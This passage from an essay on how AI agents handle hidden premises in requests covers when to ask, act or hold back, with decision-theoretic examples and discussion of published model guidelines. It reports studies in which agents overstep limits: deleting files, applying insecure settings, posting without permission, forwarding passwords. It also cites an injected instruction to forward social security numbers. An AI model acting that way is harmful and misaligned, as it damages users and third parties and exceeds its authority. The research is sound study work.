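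It is uncertain how often real tools hide records in this way. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 418 lookup tools. Among the tools that came from outside benchmarks and limited how many results they returned, about 40% (85 tools) gave no sign that more existed. In 73 of these 85, the underlying service had reported that there were more results and the tool's own code had dropped that information. However, nearly all of the 85 return at least ten results, enough to show two people with the same name. Only four of the 418 clearly returned just the first of several matches, and three of those were in benchmarks.

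### Bad guesses without a deceiver

Each of these tasks depends on a single premise that the researchers chose. In messier tasks, agents also make poor assumptions about missing information when the user is honest and means no harm.

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, describe "blind goal-directedness", a tendency to pursue a goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. They tested nine models on 90 tasks in a simulated desktop, 30 of which had ambiguous or incomplete instructions. In one, the user says there should be a script in the current folder that tidies up files, and asks the agent to run it. The folder contains two scripts. Agents often picked one by its name without reading it, and the script deleted all the files. In another example, an agent filling in a tax form assumed that the user was a citizen with a disability because that lowered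 the tax.

On the ambiguous tasks, the agents set out to do something of this kind in 74.0% of cases and completed it in 42.6%. Across all 90 tasks, they set out to do it in 80.8% of cases and completed it in 41.3%. Ordinary work would produce much lower rates, because the researchers had refined the tasks in pilot runs until they reliably produced this behaviour. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier.

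Telling the agents to pause and reflect on the context before each step reduced the share of tasks in which they set out to do something harmful or senseless, from 63% to 21% for Claude Opus 4 and from 84% to 44% for GPT-4.1. But the agents didn't always act on their reflections. One wrote that a file permission setting was insecure, recommended a safer one and then applied the insecure one. Another pointed out that a 20,000 GB partition would not fit on a 54 GB disk and went ahead because the user had asked for it. Asking either agent a critical question would have done little, since both had already identified the problem.

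*DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced four kinds of fault into tasks that models could normally complete: a false premise, an unclear intention, a missing or wrong detail, and ambiguous wording. Across seven models, a false premise reduced success by an average of 41% (relative to the original task) when the agent worked directly with an operating system or database, and by 34% when it worked through online services. In the operating-system and database tasks, agents faced with a false premise or a missing or wrong detail used a high-risk tool before seeking clarification in about 70% of cases. This figure doesn't measure damage, since using a high-risk tool may do no harm.

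Bao and colleagues also let the agents question a simulated user. In the operating-system and database tasks, this raised success by an average of about 20 points when a detail was missing or wrong but only about 8 points when a premise was false. One likely reason is that a missing detail leaves a visible gap, such as a command with no file name, and a false premise does not. This gives some support to reconstruction, which would make the premise explicit so the agent could ask about it.

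On tasks involving online services, agents performed worse when they had the option to ask questions, by 25 points if the wording was ambiguous. Some stopped producing commands in the required format after switching to conversation. Others mistook a technical error for a problem with the request and gave up.

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched for failures automatically. It started with 66 ordinary computer tasks and had a model write 361 slightly altered instructions, each meant to make a particular accident more likely while remaining harmless and realistic. An agent carried out the instruction, and if nothing went wrong, a model reworded it for another attempt, up to ten times. In one case the user wanted a restricted account for remote login, and the agent turned on password login for the entire system.

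For Claude 4.5 Haiku, this search produced harm from 72.5% of the starting instructions in operating system tasks and 60.8% in tasks that involved several applications. For Claude 4.5 Opus, on a smaller sample, the figures were 85.0% and 86.7%. None of the Haiku tasks had led to harm in five runs with their original wording. These percentages measure how well a determined search works and would greatly overstate the risk to an ordinary user. People who checked a selection of the harms reported by the automatic grader confirmed about 80% of them.

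Tests on seven other agents give a better idea of how general the weakness is. Each agent received 117 human-verified altered instructions, three times each, and 35% to 54% of the instructions, depending on the agent, led to harm at least once. Jones and colleagues found recurring patterns, such as vague requests to clean up that led to sweeping deletions. The user had left unsaid that the agent should keep anything it wasn't sure about, and the agents didn't supply that premise.

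Reading the request charitably helps little here. An agent that correctly assumes the user is sensible and means well still doesn't know which files he would want to keep.

A further difficulty is that the danger may appear only after the agent has started work. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 tasks of this kind, all with innocent instructions, for *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*. In one group, the agent's own action does the harm, for example by forwarding a document containing passwords to someone outside the firm. Claude 4.5 Opus caused such harm in at least one of three attempts on 40% of the tasks in this group, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so on 62%. When agents refused, they usually did so within the first few steps.

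The benchmark *AgentAbstain* (2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks, each with one version in which the agent should act and one in which it should hold back. The reason for holding back is visible before the agent starts in 63% of the pairs, and emerges only as the agent uses its tools in the other 37%. An agent that reconstructed the premises of a request only once, on receiving it, would miss the reasons that emerge later. To catch them, it would have to review the premises again just before any step it couldn't reverse.

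### The model or its tools

Some of these failures are plainly the model's fault. The agent that ran the wrong script could have read it first, and the agent that applied the insecure setting had just explained why it shouldn't. Newer models have improved, at least in the reservation tasks, where all three followed up every count.

Other failures are caused by the tools. In tau-bench, an agent could have discovered the second customer only by asking every customer for more details. *Before Agents Decide* (2026) argues that agents should take steps to improve their evidence before they commit themselves. It compares these steps to turning a whole Rubik's cube, which reveals a hidden face but brings the solution no closer. Agents can take such steps only if their tools allow it. As models get better at looking for evidence, a growing share of their mistakes about facts will probably come from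 tools that don't let them find it.

Authority is different, because an agent's tools generally show which actions are possible but not which are permitted. Zhao and colleagues left authority out of their experiments. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tests it with tasks built from real cases in which agents exceeded their instructions, such as by posting a reply from a user's account without permission. Pochampally reports that four models overstepped in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, depending on the model and setup. They overstepped more often under ordinary task pressures than when an attacker had planted instructions for them to find, and less often when they asked the user first.

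Whoever deploys an agent can influence when it acts on an assumption by giving it a written policy. Pochampally gave three models a policy that said when to act and when to ask, and the models followed it with 97% to 100% accuracy. The cases were simple and artificial, but the models behaved very differently without a written rule. Making an action irreversible still lowered how often they acted, but the drop varied widely, from 17 to 63 percentage points.

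This suggests doing much of the reconstruction in advance. A bank that has worked out the hidden premises of a transfer can write a rule for each and build some of the checks into its tools. A model will probably apply these more reliably than it would devise its own. The model's reconstruction would then matter mainly for requests that nobody had foreseen. In those cases, it may well find a premise that no tool can settle. If the bank has no record of what the mother wants, for example, the agent will have to ask somebody.

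## When asking the user is worth the cost

Questions take up the user's time, and an agent that asked about everything would hardly be worth having. Decision theory offers a way to judge whether a question is worth asking, which is to compare how well the decision would turn out, on average, with the answer and without it. The difference is the value of information. Suppose for now that the user is honest and knows the answer, so that asking him settles the matter. (A user who might lie changes the calculation.)

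### Calculating the value of a question

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this idea to language models. The agent doesn't know the user's true situation, $\theta$, so it gives each possibility a probability, $b(\theta)$. If $U(\theta, a)$ is how good action $a$ would be in situation $\theta$, the best the agent can expect without asking is

$$V(b) = \max_{a} \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, U(\theta, a)$$

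If it asks question $q$ and receives answer $y$, it updates its probabilities to $b_y$ and chooses again. It can't know the answer in advance, so it averages over the possible ones:

$$V_{\text{post}}(b, q) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid q, b)\, V(b_y)$$

The value of the question is the improvement,

$$\text{VoI}(q) = V_{\text{post}}(b, q) - V(b)$$

and the agent should ask only if this is greater than $c$, the cost of the question to the user.

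The savings request shows how this works, using invented numbers. Suppose the only doubt is whether the son's role covers the transfer, and the agent thinks it 95% likely that it does. A correct transfer is worth 1, a wrong one costs 50, holding back is worth 0, and a question costs 0.1. Acting at once is then worth

$$0.95 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 50 = -1.55$$

An agent that couldn't ask would not make the transfer, for a value of 0. If it can ask and the user answers truthfully, it makes the transfer after a "yes" and doesn't after a "no", for an average value of $0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 0 = 0.95$. The answer is therefore worth 0.95, which is more than the 0.1 cost of asking, so the agent should ask.

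Now suppose a wrong transfer costs only 1, perhaps because the bank can easily reverse it. Acting at once is worth $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.90$. Asking first would raise this to 0.95, but the gain of 0.05 is less than the 0.1 cost of asking, so the agent should act without asking.

More generally, if the premise is true with probability $p$ and a wrong transfer costs $L$, a truthful answer is worth

$$\min\big(p,\ (1 - p)L\big)$$

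The second term applies when the agent would have acted without asking, and the answer lets it avoid the bad transfers. The first applies when the agent would have held back, and the answer lets it make the good ones. When the loss from a wrong transfer is 50, a careful agent that couldn't ask would leave the mother's money alone. Asking therefore makes her money no safer, but it lets the agent help the 19 sons in 20 who do have the authority. With $p$ at 0.95, asking is worthwhile once the loss from a wrong transfer exceeds 2.

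The calculation covers only the possibilities the agent includes. If the agent leaves out the possibility that the son's role might not extend to transfers, it effectively gives that possibility a probability of zero, and the calculation assigns no value to asking about it. Reconstruction would have to supply the possibility first. Critical questions could then provide candidate questions, and the value of information could help the agent choose which to ask.

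### Testing the calculation

In Dong and colleagues' procedure, the model estimates the probabilities itself. It writes a few questions, each with a fixed set of answers, predicts what the user would say in each possible situation, and re-estimates its probabilities after each imagined answer. It then asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, and repeats until no question is worth asking.

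One study had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash weigh the value of another question against its cost in four tasks: guessing an animal, diagnosing a patient, recommending a flight and shopping from a vague description. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal. In one diagnosis, the model was 90% confident of irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions, and a rule of stopping at 90% confidence would have produced that wrong answer. But the model estimated the value of another question at 0.70, against a cost of 0.05, so it kept asking and reached the right diagnosis, constipation, after the thirteenth question. In an animal game, the model stopped after eight questions with the right animal, although it was only 55% confident.

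By the researchers' count, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. On flights, GPT-4.1 earned as much asking an average of 1.5 questions as it did always asking four. On the shopping task, its scores were within 0.01 of the best-tuned confidence threshold's.

The method failed when the penalty for asking was high. With Gemini and a penalty of 0.20 per question, it scored −0.96 on the animal and diagnosis tasks, whereas never asking scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates asks only when it expects to gain, so on average it should not do worse than one that never asks. Gemini was therefore probably overestimating how much the answers would help. Both models' probabilities were less accurate for diagnoses than for animals, which is a problem because the calculation matters most when the stakes are high.

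### How people decide

People also seem to weigh uncertainty against the cost of a mistake, though perhaps not very finely. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, propose that people ask when they would otherwise risk regretting their choice. Expected regret is how much worse the best available action, $r^*$, would turn out than the action they would have chosen with full information, averaged over the other person's possible goals, $g$:

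$$\sum_{g} P(g)\,\big[\max_{r} U(g, r) - U(g, r^*)\big]$$

The expected regret of the best choice without asking equals the value of a question that removes all doubt. For example, if a wrong transfer loses 50, the best choice without asking is not to make the transfer. This misses a gain of 1 in 95% of cases, so the expected regret is 0.95.

In one experiment, 125 people chose how to answer questions such as a customer's "What drinks do you have?" They asked what the customer wanted more often when the bar had many drinks and the customer was equally likely to want a cocktail or a soft drink. When the bar had few drinks, they tended to list them all, and uncertainty about what the customer wanted made no clear difference to how often they asked.

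The second experiment used instructions, which are closer to the requests an agent receives. For example, a friend might ask for a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. Some uncertainty, as with two cabinets, raised the rated likelihood of asking by about 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100. More uncertainty, as with three, didn't raise it further. The risk of a serious mistake, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, added only about 4 points. This looks more like a habit of asking whenever something is unclear than a careful calculation. But people became steadily less willing to act as uncertainty grew, and they were only imagining these situations.

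### How often models ask

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed one or two details from tasks that agents could otherwise do and let the agents question a simulated user. On tasks with many tools, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of runs, and the share of tasks it completed at least once in three attempts rose from 42% to 74%. Claude Opus 4.5 asked in only 73% of runs but improved almost as much, from 47% to 78%, and gained about twice as much per question. On coding tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and improved from 69% to 91%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

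Agents also adjust how many questions they ask to what they are told about the user's time. Pu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the user and compared the share of a task's intermediate goals it met with its share when it couldn't ask questions. When told to disturb the user only to avoid a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 percentage points. With no description, it asked 186 and gained 23.3 points, and when told the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 and gained 25.6. The first 62 extra questions added 6.6 points and the next 80 added only 2.3, which suggests that the model asked many of its most useful questions first.

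Agents seem much worse at noticing missing rules. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tools) on 48 tasks. Each task had a complete version and six in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. Agents asked for clarification in only 8.5% to 10.7% of the incomplete tasks in three of the harnesses, and in 26.6% in the fourth.

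Nobody answered these questions, so the researchers estimated the effect of answers by substituting each system's results on the complete version of the task. By this estimate, answers would have raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. Agents finished 77.5% of the tasks with missing constraints, about as many as with complete instructions, but broke at least one of the intended rules every time. The 0% success rate is a harsh measure, since nobody had told the agents the rules, but the estimates also imply that they asked about them in no more than about a tenth of these runs.

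Authority in the savings request resembles a missing constraint because an agent can finish the transfer without knowing whether the son has the authority. If the agent didn't know which account to use, it couldn't finish, so it would have to notice the gap.

Agents that search the web and write long reports show a similar pattern. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from research questions and recorded whether the agent asked about the gap, stated an assumption and continued, or showed no sign of noticing. On the vaguest questions, GPT-5.4 showed no sign of noticing in 55% to 74% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and asked in 13% to 18%. Two smaller agents built for this kind of research asked in at most 2% of cases.

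In one case, the full question was about using an inhaled drug to treat bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, the agent wrote mostly about bleeding from the lungs, and its score for covering what the user needed fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Across the study, citations stayed about as accurate as before. A user could easily trust such a report because its sources support it, and not realise that it answers a different question.

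### Questions about complete instructions

An agent can also ask too much. In *From Topology-Optimization Brief to Solver-Checked Release*, Yang and Wang (2026) had agents turn 50 written briefs for mechanical parts into precise specifications. Forty briefs were complete, seven lacked a fact, and three described impossible problems that the agent should refuse. When agents could ask questions, a program with the right answers replied.

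| When the agent could ask | GPT-6.1-Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 44 right | Not tested |
| About anything | 50 right, 59 questions | 46 right, 7 questions |
| Only about values it had marked as assumed | 47 right, 6 questions | 47 right, 5 questions |

Letting GPT-6.1-Sol ask questions corrected all six of its misreadings, five of which were on briefs that lacked a fact. But it asked 45 of its 59 questions about 26 of the complete briefs. Yang and Wang didn't check whether those briefs already contained the answers, so some of the questions may have been reasonable. Two of Claude's four errors came from mixing up units, and asking for a missing fact wouldn't have prevented those.

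Whether GPT-6.1-Sol asked too much depends on how serious a mistake would be. It asked 53 more questions than the restricted version and got three more briefs right, which is about 18 questions for each extra correct brief. One of the misreadings it made when it couldn't ask produced a part that deflected under load about 2.6 times as much as it should have. An engineer about to manufacture that part would probably answer 18 questions to avoid the mistake, but one sketching ideas probably wouldn't.

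### Training agents to ask

A good question is useless if the agent does nothing with the answer. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, train agents with this in mind. From the same point in a conversation, they run the agent several times after it asks a particular question and several times while it carries on as it likes. The difference in average results is the "residual query value":

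$$g_{\pi}(h, z) = Q^{\pi}(h, z) - V^{\pi}(h)$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $z$ is what the question is about and $\pi$ is the agent. $Q^{\pi}$ is the expected result if the agent asks first, and $V^{\pi}$ is the expected result if it carries on without asking. The ordinary value of information assumes that the agent makes the best use of the answer, whereas the residual value can be negative if the agent misuses it. The residual value is zero if the agent ignores the answer or if the answer couldn't affect the choice, for instance if the agent asks which airline the user prefers when both available flights are with the same one.

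When trained to ask questions with a high residual value, the small model Qwen3-4B had the highest average score in all ten test settings. On travel planning it scored 63.7%, compared with 26.7% before training and 50.5% for the best alternative method. The gain was much smaller on requests that contained a false premise, where it scored 61.3%, compared with 57.2% before training and 60.2% for the best alternative. It fully corrected the false premises in only about half of those requests. This kind of training may therefore help more with details the user left out than with the user's mistakes, although all the users were simulated.

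### The cost of holding back

The savings calculation set the value of holding back at zero. In practice the value is negative, and how negative depends partly on how the assistant holds back. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 480 people eight chatbot responses each, to requests that could be innocent or harmful. Participants imagined having a particular motive and then rated full help and four kinds of refusal.

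Participants liked full help best, whatever motive they imagined having. They liked flat refusals least, and refusals that included an explanation or an offer of something related did somewhat better. The refusal they disliked least was "partial compliance", which gives general information without saying that anything is missing. It lowered ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

This supports doing part of a task when the agent can't justify doing all of it. But an agent shouldn't copy the form of partial compliance the study tested, because an honest user might not realise that the agent had held something back. If the agent fills in the transfer form without sending it, it should tell the son that the money hasn't moved. The study didn't test clarifying questions, which might annoy people less than refusals because they give people a way to get what they want.

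### Every open claim, or only when it pays

An agent could follow a stricter rule and ask about every claim it can't settle, however likely the claim is to be true. The look-or-ask standard works roughly like this, and its main advantage is that the agent doesn't have to estimate probabilities. In the savings example, an agent that is too trusting might put the chance that the son has authority at 99.9%. If a wrong transfer is worth −50, asking seems to be worth only $0.001 \times 50 = 0.05$, so the agent makes the transfer without asking. If the true figure is 95%, the transfer's expected value is −1.55. Models that read requests charitably are likely to make this kind of error.

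The strict rule also protects people outside the conversation. Dong and colleagues measure success by how well an action suits the user, and an agent that used that measure for the savings request could ignore the mother's loss. The strict rule would also be easier for a bank to enforce, because the bank can see from a transcript whether the agent asked, but can't easily tell whether the agent's probabilities were reasonable.

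The best argument for asking only when the likely benefit outweighs the burden on the user is that, as noted earlier, nobody could list everything a request depends on. Any workable version of the strict rule has to leave out some claims, and it is hard to see how to choose them sensibly without considering how likely each one is to be false and how much harm would follow if it were. Asking too many questions may also make the important ones less effective, because a user who has already answered ten pointless questions will probably say yes to the eleventh without reading it.

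When the stakes are high, though, the two rules nearly always agree. If a wrong transfer costs 5,000 instead of 50, a question that costs 0.1 is worth asking unless the agent is more than 99.998% sure. The rules differ mainly when little is at stake or when the agent is almost certain. For small stakes, asking only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost seems clearly better, since most people would rather rename a file twice than discuss it first. Near-certainty is more dangerous because it may be overconfidence. To guard against this, the bank could set a minimum level of doubt, such as 1%, about whether the user is authorized to make any transfer to a new account. With a possible loss of 50, the question would then be worth at least 0.5, which is more than its cost of 0.1, so the agent would ask however confident it was.

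### Stating the assumption and going on

A third option is for the agent to state its assumptions and carry on. This interrupts the user less than a question does, because he only has to reply if something is wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reading the statement costs the user 0.01 and that he catches half the mistakes before they do any harm.

| What the agent does | A wrong transfer costs 50 | A wrong transfer costs 1 |
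|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | −1.55 | 0.90 |
| Holds back | 0 | 0 |
| Asks first | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| States the assumption and acts | −0.31 | 0.92 |

Stating the assumption is the best choice when mistakes do little harm, but worse than doing nothing when they do great harm. In that second case, it would be better than asking only if it prevented more than 96% of the harm, and a bank transfer may be impossible to reverse by the time the son reads the message.

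The evidence so far for stating an assumption and proceeding is not encouraging. In Wen and colleagues' study, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports whose agents hadn't noticed the gap, in three of the four conditions. The researchers suggest that agents may notice the larger gaps, where any guess is likely to be wrong, so the result doesn't mean that stating an assumption makes a report worse. But it does show that a stated assumption can still be a bad guess, and the user may discover this only after reading a long report.

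Users may also find it hard to tell which assumptions matter. Yang and Wang had GPT-6.1-Sol mark the source of every value without letting it ask questions. The marks flagged all eight of its wrong specifications but also most of the right ones, so an engineer would have had to check nearly everything. The marks were more useful for limiting what the agent could ask about, which cut its questions from 59 to 6.

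Stating assumptions therefore works best when the agent makes only a few, puts them where the user will see them, and can still undo the action. For the savings request, it could prepare the transfer, tell the son that it is assuming his role covers a payment of this size, and wait for him to confirm before sending the money. This is effectively a question, but he can answer it in one word.

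## Testing premises when the user may be lying

A thief can confirm that his role covers the transfer as easily as an honest son can. The calculations so far assumed that users answer truthfully. If they might not, a question is worth asking only if people with the authority would tend to answer differently from people without it.

### Answers that everyone would give

Keep the last section's numbers: a 95% chance that the man has the authority, 1 for a correct transfer, −50 for a wrong one, 0 for holding back and −0.1 for a question. If $T$ means that he has the authority and $p$ is its probability before the question, then after a "yes" the probability is

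$$P(T \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid T)\,p}{P(\text{yes} \mid T)\,p + P(\text{yes} \mid \text{not } T)\,(1 - p)}$$

When everyone says "yes", both conditional probabilities on the right are 1, and the fraction reduces to $p$. The assistant is still 95% sure, making the transfer is still worth −1.55, and it should still hold back. Asking has gained it nothing and lowered its payoff by 0.1. An assistant that treats the "yes" as settling the matter does much worse. It makes the transfer and ends up with −1.65, which is worse than if it had never asked and done nothing.

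Suppose instead that the assistant can check with the bank, and that this check catches 90% of the people who lack the authority and never rejects anyone who has it. Transferring the money whenever the check finds no problem is worth

$$0.95 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 0.1 \times 50 = 0.70$$

before the cost of the check. Without the check, the best the assistant could do was 0.

The check has to be fairly good to be useful. If it catches a share $d$ of the false cases, the value is $0.95 - 2.5(1 - d)$, which is positive only when $d$ is above 62%. If it caught only half of them, the assistant would hold back whatever the result. If a wrong transfer cost 5,000, the check would have to catch more than 99.6% of the false cases.

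Asking the user is also a check of this kind, where $d$ is the share of people without the authority who would admit it. If four in five of them are honest sons who only pay the bills and would say so, asking is worth 0.45 before subtracting the drawbacks of asking. If they are all thieves, none would admit it and asking is worth nothing. The same question can therefore help at one bank but not at another, and it will stop helping at the first once thieves hear about the assistant.

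Economists call a message that is free to send and impossible to verify "cheap talk". Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such messages can still carry information, and can carry more when the two sides' interests are closer. A user who says which of two reservations he means wants the agent to cancel the right one, so his answer is informative even though the agent can't verify it. A thief who is asked whether he has authority wants to mislead the assistant, so his answer tells it little.

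OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, contains an example that follows this reasoning. A user who says he is a 41-year-old father of two young daughters asks the assistant to change his mind about a candidate. The assistant may give general arguments for the other side but shouldn't tailor political persuasion to him, because anyone who wanted to manipulate such a man could pretend to be him.

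There are exceptions, in which a question helps even though the user is free to lie:

- It may deter him. A thief may not want to leave a false statement in writing, and for the calculation a thief who gives up counts as one the check has caught. This works less well against somebody who sends thousands of messages automatically, since the extra "yes" costs him almost nothing.
- It may commit him to something checkable. "Yes, I'm allowed to" gives the bank nothing to look up, whereas "I've had power of attorney since March" does.
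- It may expose an inconsistency. He may say that his mother opened the receiving account years ago, when the bank's records show that it is a week old.

The last two depend on a record that the assistant has to consult. An inconsistency within the man's own story is weaker evidence, because honest people misremember dates and a careful liar rehearses them to keep them consistent.

### What a model can check

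Whether a model can check a premise depends on what evidence exists outside the user's control. If the user uploads a letter of authority that he could have forged, it is little better than his word that he has authority. Phoning his mother to confirm doesn't help either if he supplied the number.

| Hidden premise | Evidence he doesn't control | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fact: the receiving account is hers | The name the receiving bank holds | Whether somebody else can draw on it |
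| Authority: his role covers the transfer | Her bank's record of who may act for her | Whether he is the man in the record |
| Authority: she agrees | A call to the number her bank already has | Whether somebody has misled or pressured her |
| Purpose: he wants to help her | Almost none | Nearly everything |

Facts are often checkable because someone other than the user has usually recorded them. Authority is checkable where an institution keeps a list of who may do what, as banks and many employers do. Within families, authority often rests on an unrecorded conversation, and then the only evidence is another person's word. A model can seldom check purpose. Usually it can only notice that the request fits the stated purpose badly, and a competent liar will choose a purpose that fits.

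When an assistant can't check one premise, it can sometimes check another instead. If the savings go to an account in the mother's sole name, it matters much less why her son wants to move them, because a thief would gain little unless he also controlled that account. Similarly, an assistant asked to forward Ana's mail can't tell whether the man wants to serve her clients or read what she wrote about him, but it can forward only messages from the clients her manager has assigned to him. Reconstruction is more useful for finding such checks than for asking whether the user means well. Once the assistant has written down "the transfer serves her", it can look for a fact that would make the transfer reasonably safe even if the son's motives were bad.

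An assistant needs little evidence from the user to test whether the requested means suits the goal. In another of OpenAI's examples, someone asks how to copy a doctor's signature so that an insurer will approve a claim faster. The goal is acceptable and may well be sincere, but forging a signature is the wrong way to achieve it. The assistant should decline to help with the forgery and offer to help with an appeal, which it can do without deciding whether to believe the user.

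### Choosing one response for everyone

When an assistant can't distinguish between the people who send a message, whatever it does for one of them it does for all. It can then stop guessing who this user is and choose the response that works out best across everyone likely to send the same words. If $m$ is the message, $t$ is a kind of sender and $U(t, a)$ is how well response $a$ turns out when that kind of person receives it, the assistant should choose

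$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_t P(t \mid m)\, U(t, a)$$

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models recommends much the same exercise. Since Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to, it should imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and ask which policy would be best overall. It might refuse a request that only one sender in a million would misuse, if the harm would be grave, and agree to one that most senders would misuse, if the harm would be slight. The user's stated reasons can shift this judgment in either direction, although people may pose as professionals to get help.

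Under this approach, an unverified reason can be evidence without being proof. A user who asks about shoplifting and says "I run a small shop" is more likely to be a shopkeeper than one who gives no reason, because some thieves won't bother to make up a claim like that. But the claim will become weaker evidence as more thieves learn that it gets them an answer.

The approach becomes more useful when the assistant has more options than helping and refusing. OpenAI's example is a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The model should name common methods without explaining in detail how to carry them out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general answer gives a shopkeeper 0.8 units of benefit and causes 0.5 units of harm when a thief reads it. Also suppose that detailed instructions give a shopkeeper 1 unit of benefit and cause 20 units of harm when a thief reads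 them.

| Share of senders who are thieves | Refuse | General answer | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.67 | −1.10 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.15 | −9.50 |

The general answer is the best of the three responses whenever thieves make up between about 1% and 62% of senders. An assistant with only a rough idea of that share can therefore still choose well. If it could only give full details or refuse, it would need to know whether the share was above or below 5%.

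OpenAI has built this idea into training. Its models had previously learned mainly to refuse requests they judged unsafe to answer. With GPT-5 in August 2025, the company introduced safe-completion training, which is based on the answer rather than the request. It penalises answers that break the safety rules, more heavily for worse violations, and rewards the remaining answers for being helpful. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company changed the refusal style in the *Model Spec* to match in September 2025 and expected this to make responses more helpful and transparent.

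The study of refusals by Zheng and colleagues, described earlier, gives some reason to think users would accept this, since participants minded a general answer less than any other kind of refusal. Their ratings depended most on whether a response matched what they expected, and the motive they had been told to imagine made almost no difference.

But the nine models in the study, all from 2025 or earlier, seldom gave such general answers. The researchers also tested five reward models, which score answers during training, and GPT-4o as a judge. These often ranked the general answer below every other kind of refusal, so training may have discouraged the response that best suits an uncertain case.

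In the study, participants playing malicious users reacted worse to refusals than those playing innocent ones, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that detecting intent accurately would still add a lot of value. Since all the motives were imaginary, this is weak evidence about how real deceivers behave.

Limiting the content of an answer withholds details from users who have a good reason to want them, such as a security consultant. It also can't stop a patient deceiver from collecting harmless pieces in separate conversations and assembling them.

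Actions are harder to limit, because an assistant can't make a transfer in general terms. But it can often choose a safer version. OpenAI suggests that an assistant asked to delete old promotional emails archive them instead, so that the user can get them back. For the savings request, the bank could hold the transfer for a day and notify the mother through the contact details it already has. This protects her from a thief, a fraudster who has deceived her son, or a mistyped account number, and the assistant doesn't have to decide which it is facing. If the son is honest, the transfer is delayed by a day, which matters only if the deadline is real.

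### What OpenAI tells its models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) treats questions about purpose very differently from questions about actions. It tells models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous. If the user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, the model should normally comply, and it should "never ask the user to clarify their intent" in order to decide whether to refuse.

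In one example, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. The model should do the calculation, which is ordinary geometry, and add a safety note. Asking whether he intends to build the bomb would break the rule. If he says he wants to buy enough explosives to fill it, the model should refuse, even though the calculation is the same.

The different treatment makes sense as a matter of evidence. Hardly anyone with an innocent purpose claims a criminal one, so an admission is informative in a way that a denial isn't. (OpenAI's stated reason is different: helping after an admission would implicitly endorse the plan.)

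The argument about uninformative answers supports the ban on asking, but not the assumption of good intent. If an answer would tell the assistant nothing, the assistant still has its earlier estimate of the user's intent, and for some requests that estimate would justify refusing. OpenAI covers the most dangerous of these requests with limits that apply whatever the user's purpose. For instance, a model may describe methamphetamine in general terms but may not give anyone a recipe with exact quantities and temperatures.

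OpenAI accepts that some misuse will get through. It concedes that advice on deterring shoplifters could help shoplifters and calls this "not ideal", but considers it impractical to withhold everything that could be misused. It treats such cases as misuse by people and can penalize their accounts. OpenAI also wants the model to trust users on some questions of authority. If a user supplies an alumni directory and asks for a list of the phone numbers in it, the model should assume that the user has the right to share the file, because it will often lack the context to judge. The company may also block requests or monitor for unusual activity, which can detect patterns that no single conversation reveals, such as fifty accounts sending the same message about a mother's savings.

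The document encourages questions when a model takes actions. The model should weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of asking, try to fill the gap from context or trusted outside sources, and ask the user only if it is still uncertain. OpenAI gives a mistaken financial transaction as an example of an error that may be irreversible. Before a sensitive or irreversible action, the model should say what information it will send and to whom, and whether the recipient looks trustworthy.

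These questions mostly arise when the user and the assistant want the same thing. In one example, a user pastes an article about productivity and asks for a summary to send to his team. The article's last line is an instruction to search his email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The model should summarise the article and ask whether he really wants the search. His answer is informative because he isn't the one deceiving the model. The honest son with a fraudster on the phone is in the same position, and he might stop if the assistant told him the receiving account was new and not in his mother's name.

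A thief asked to confirm the transfer would do so. OpenAI tells models to consider what third parties would want and to avoid disrupting people other than the user. But, as with the look-or-ask standard, the son's confirmation can't replace his mother's consent. An assistant that handles other people's money also needs a rule about whose answer counts.

OpenAI updated the document again in August 2026, partly to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The change brings OpenAI's published rules closer to the proposal, at least for premises about facts.

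In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested whether OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, using 596 short conversations that covered every section dealing with text. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%, as graded by another model. Some of the improvement was to be expected because the rules had changed since the older models were trained. A more important limitation here is that the conversations were simple everyday ones, without trick prompts, and left out tasks in which the model acts as an agent. The scores therefore show little about how a model would treat a user who lies to get it to move money.

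### Objections to testing premises

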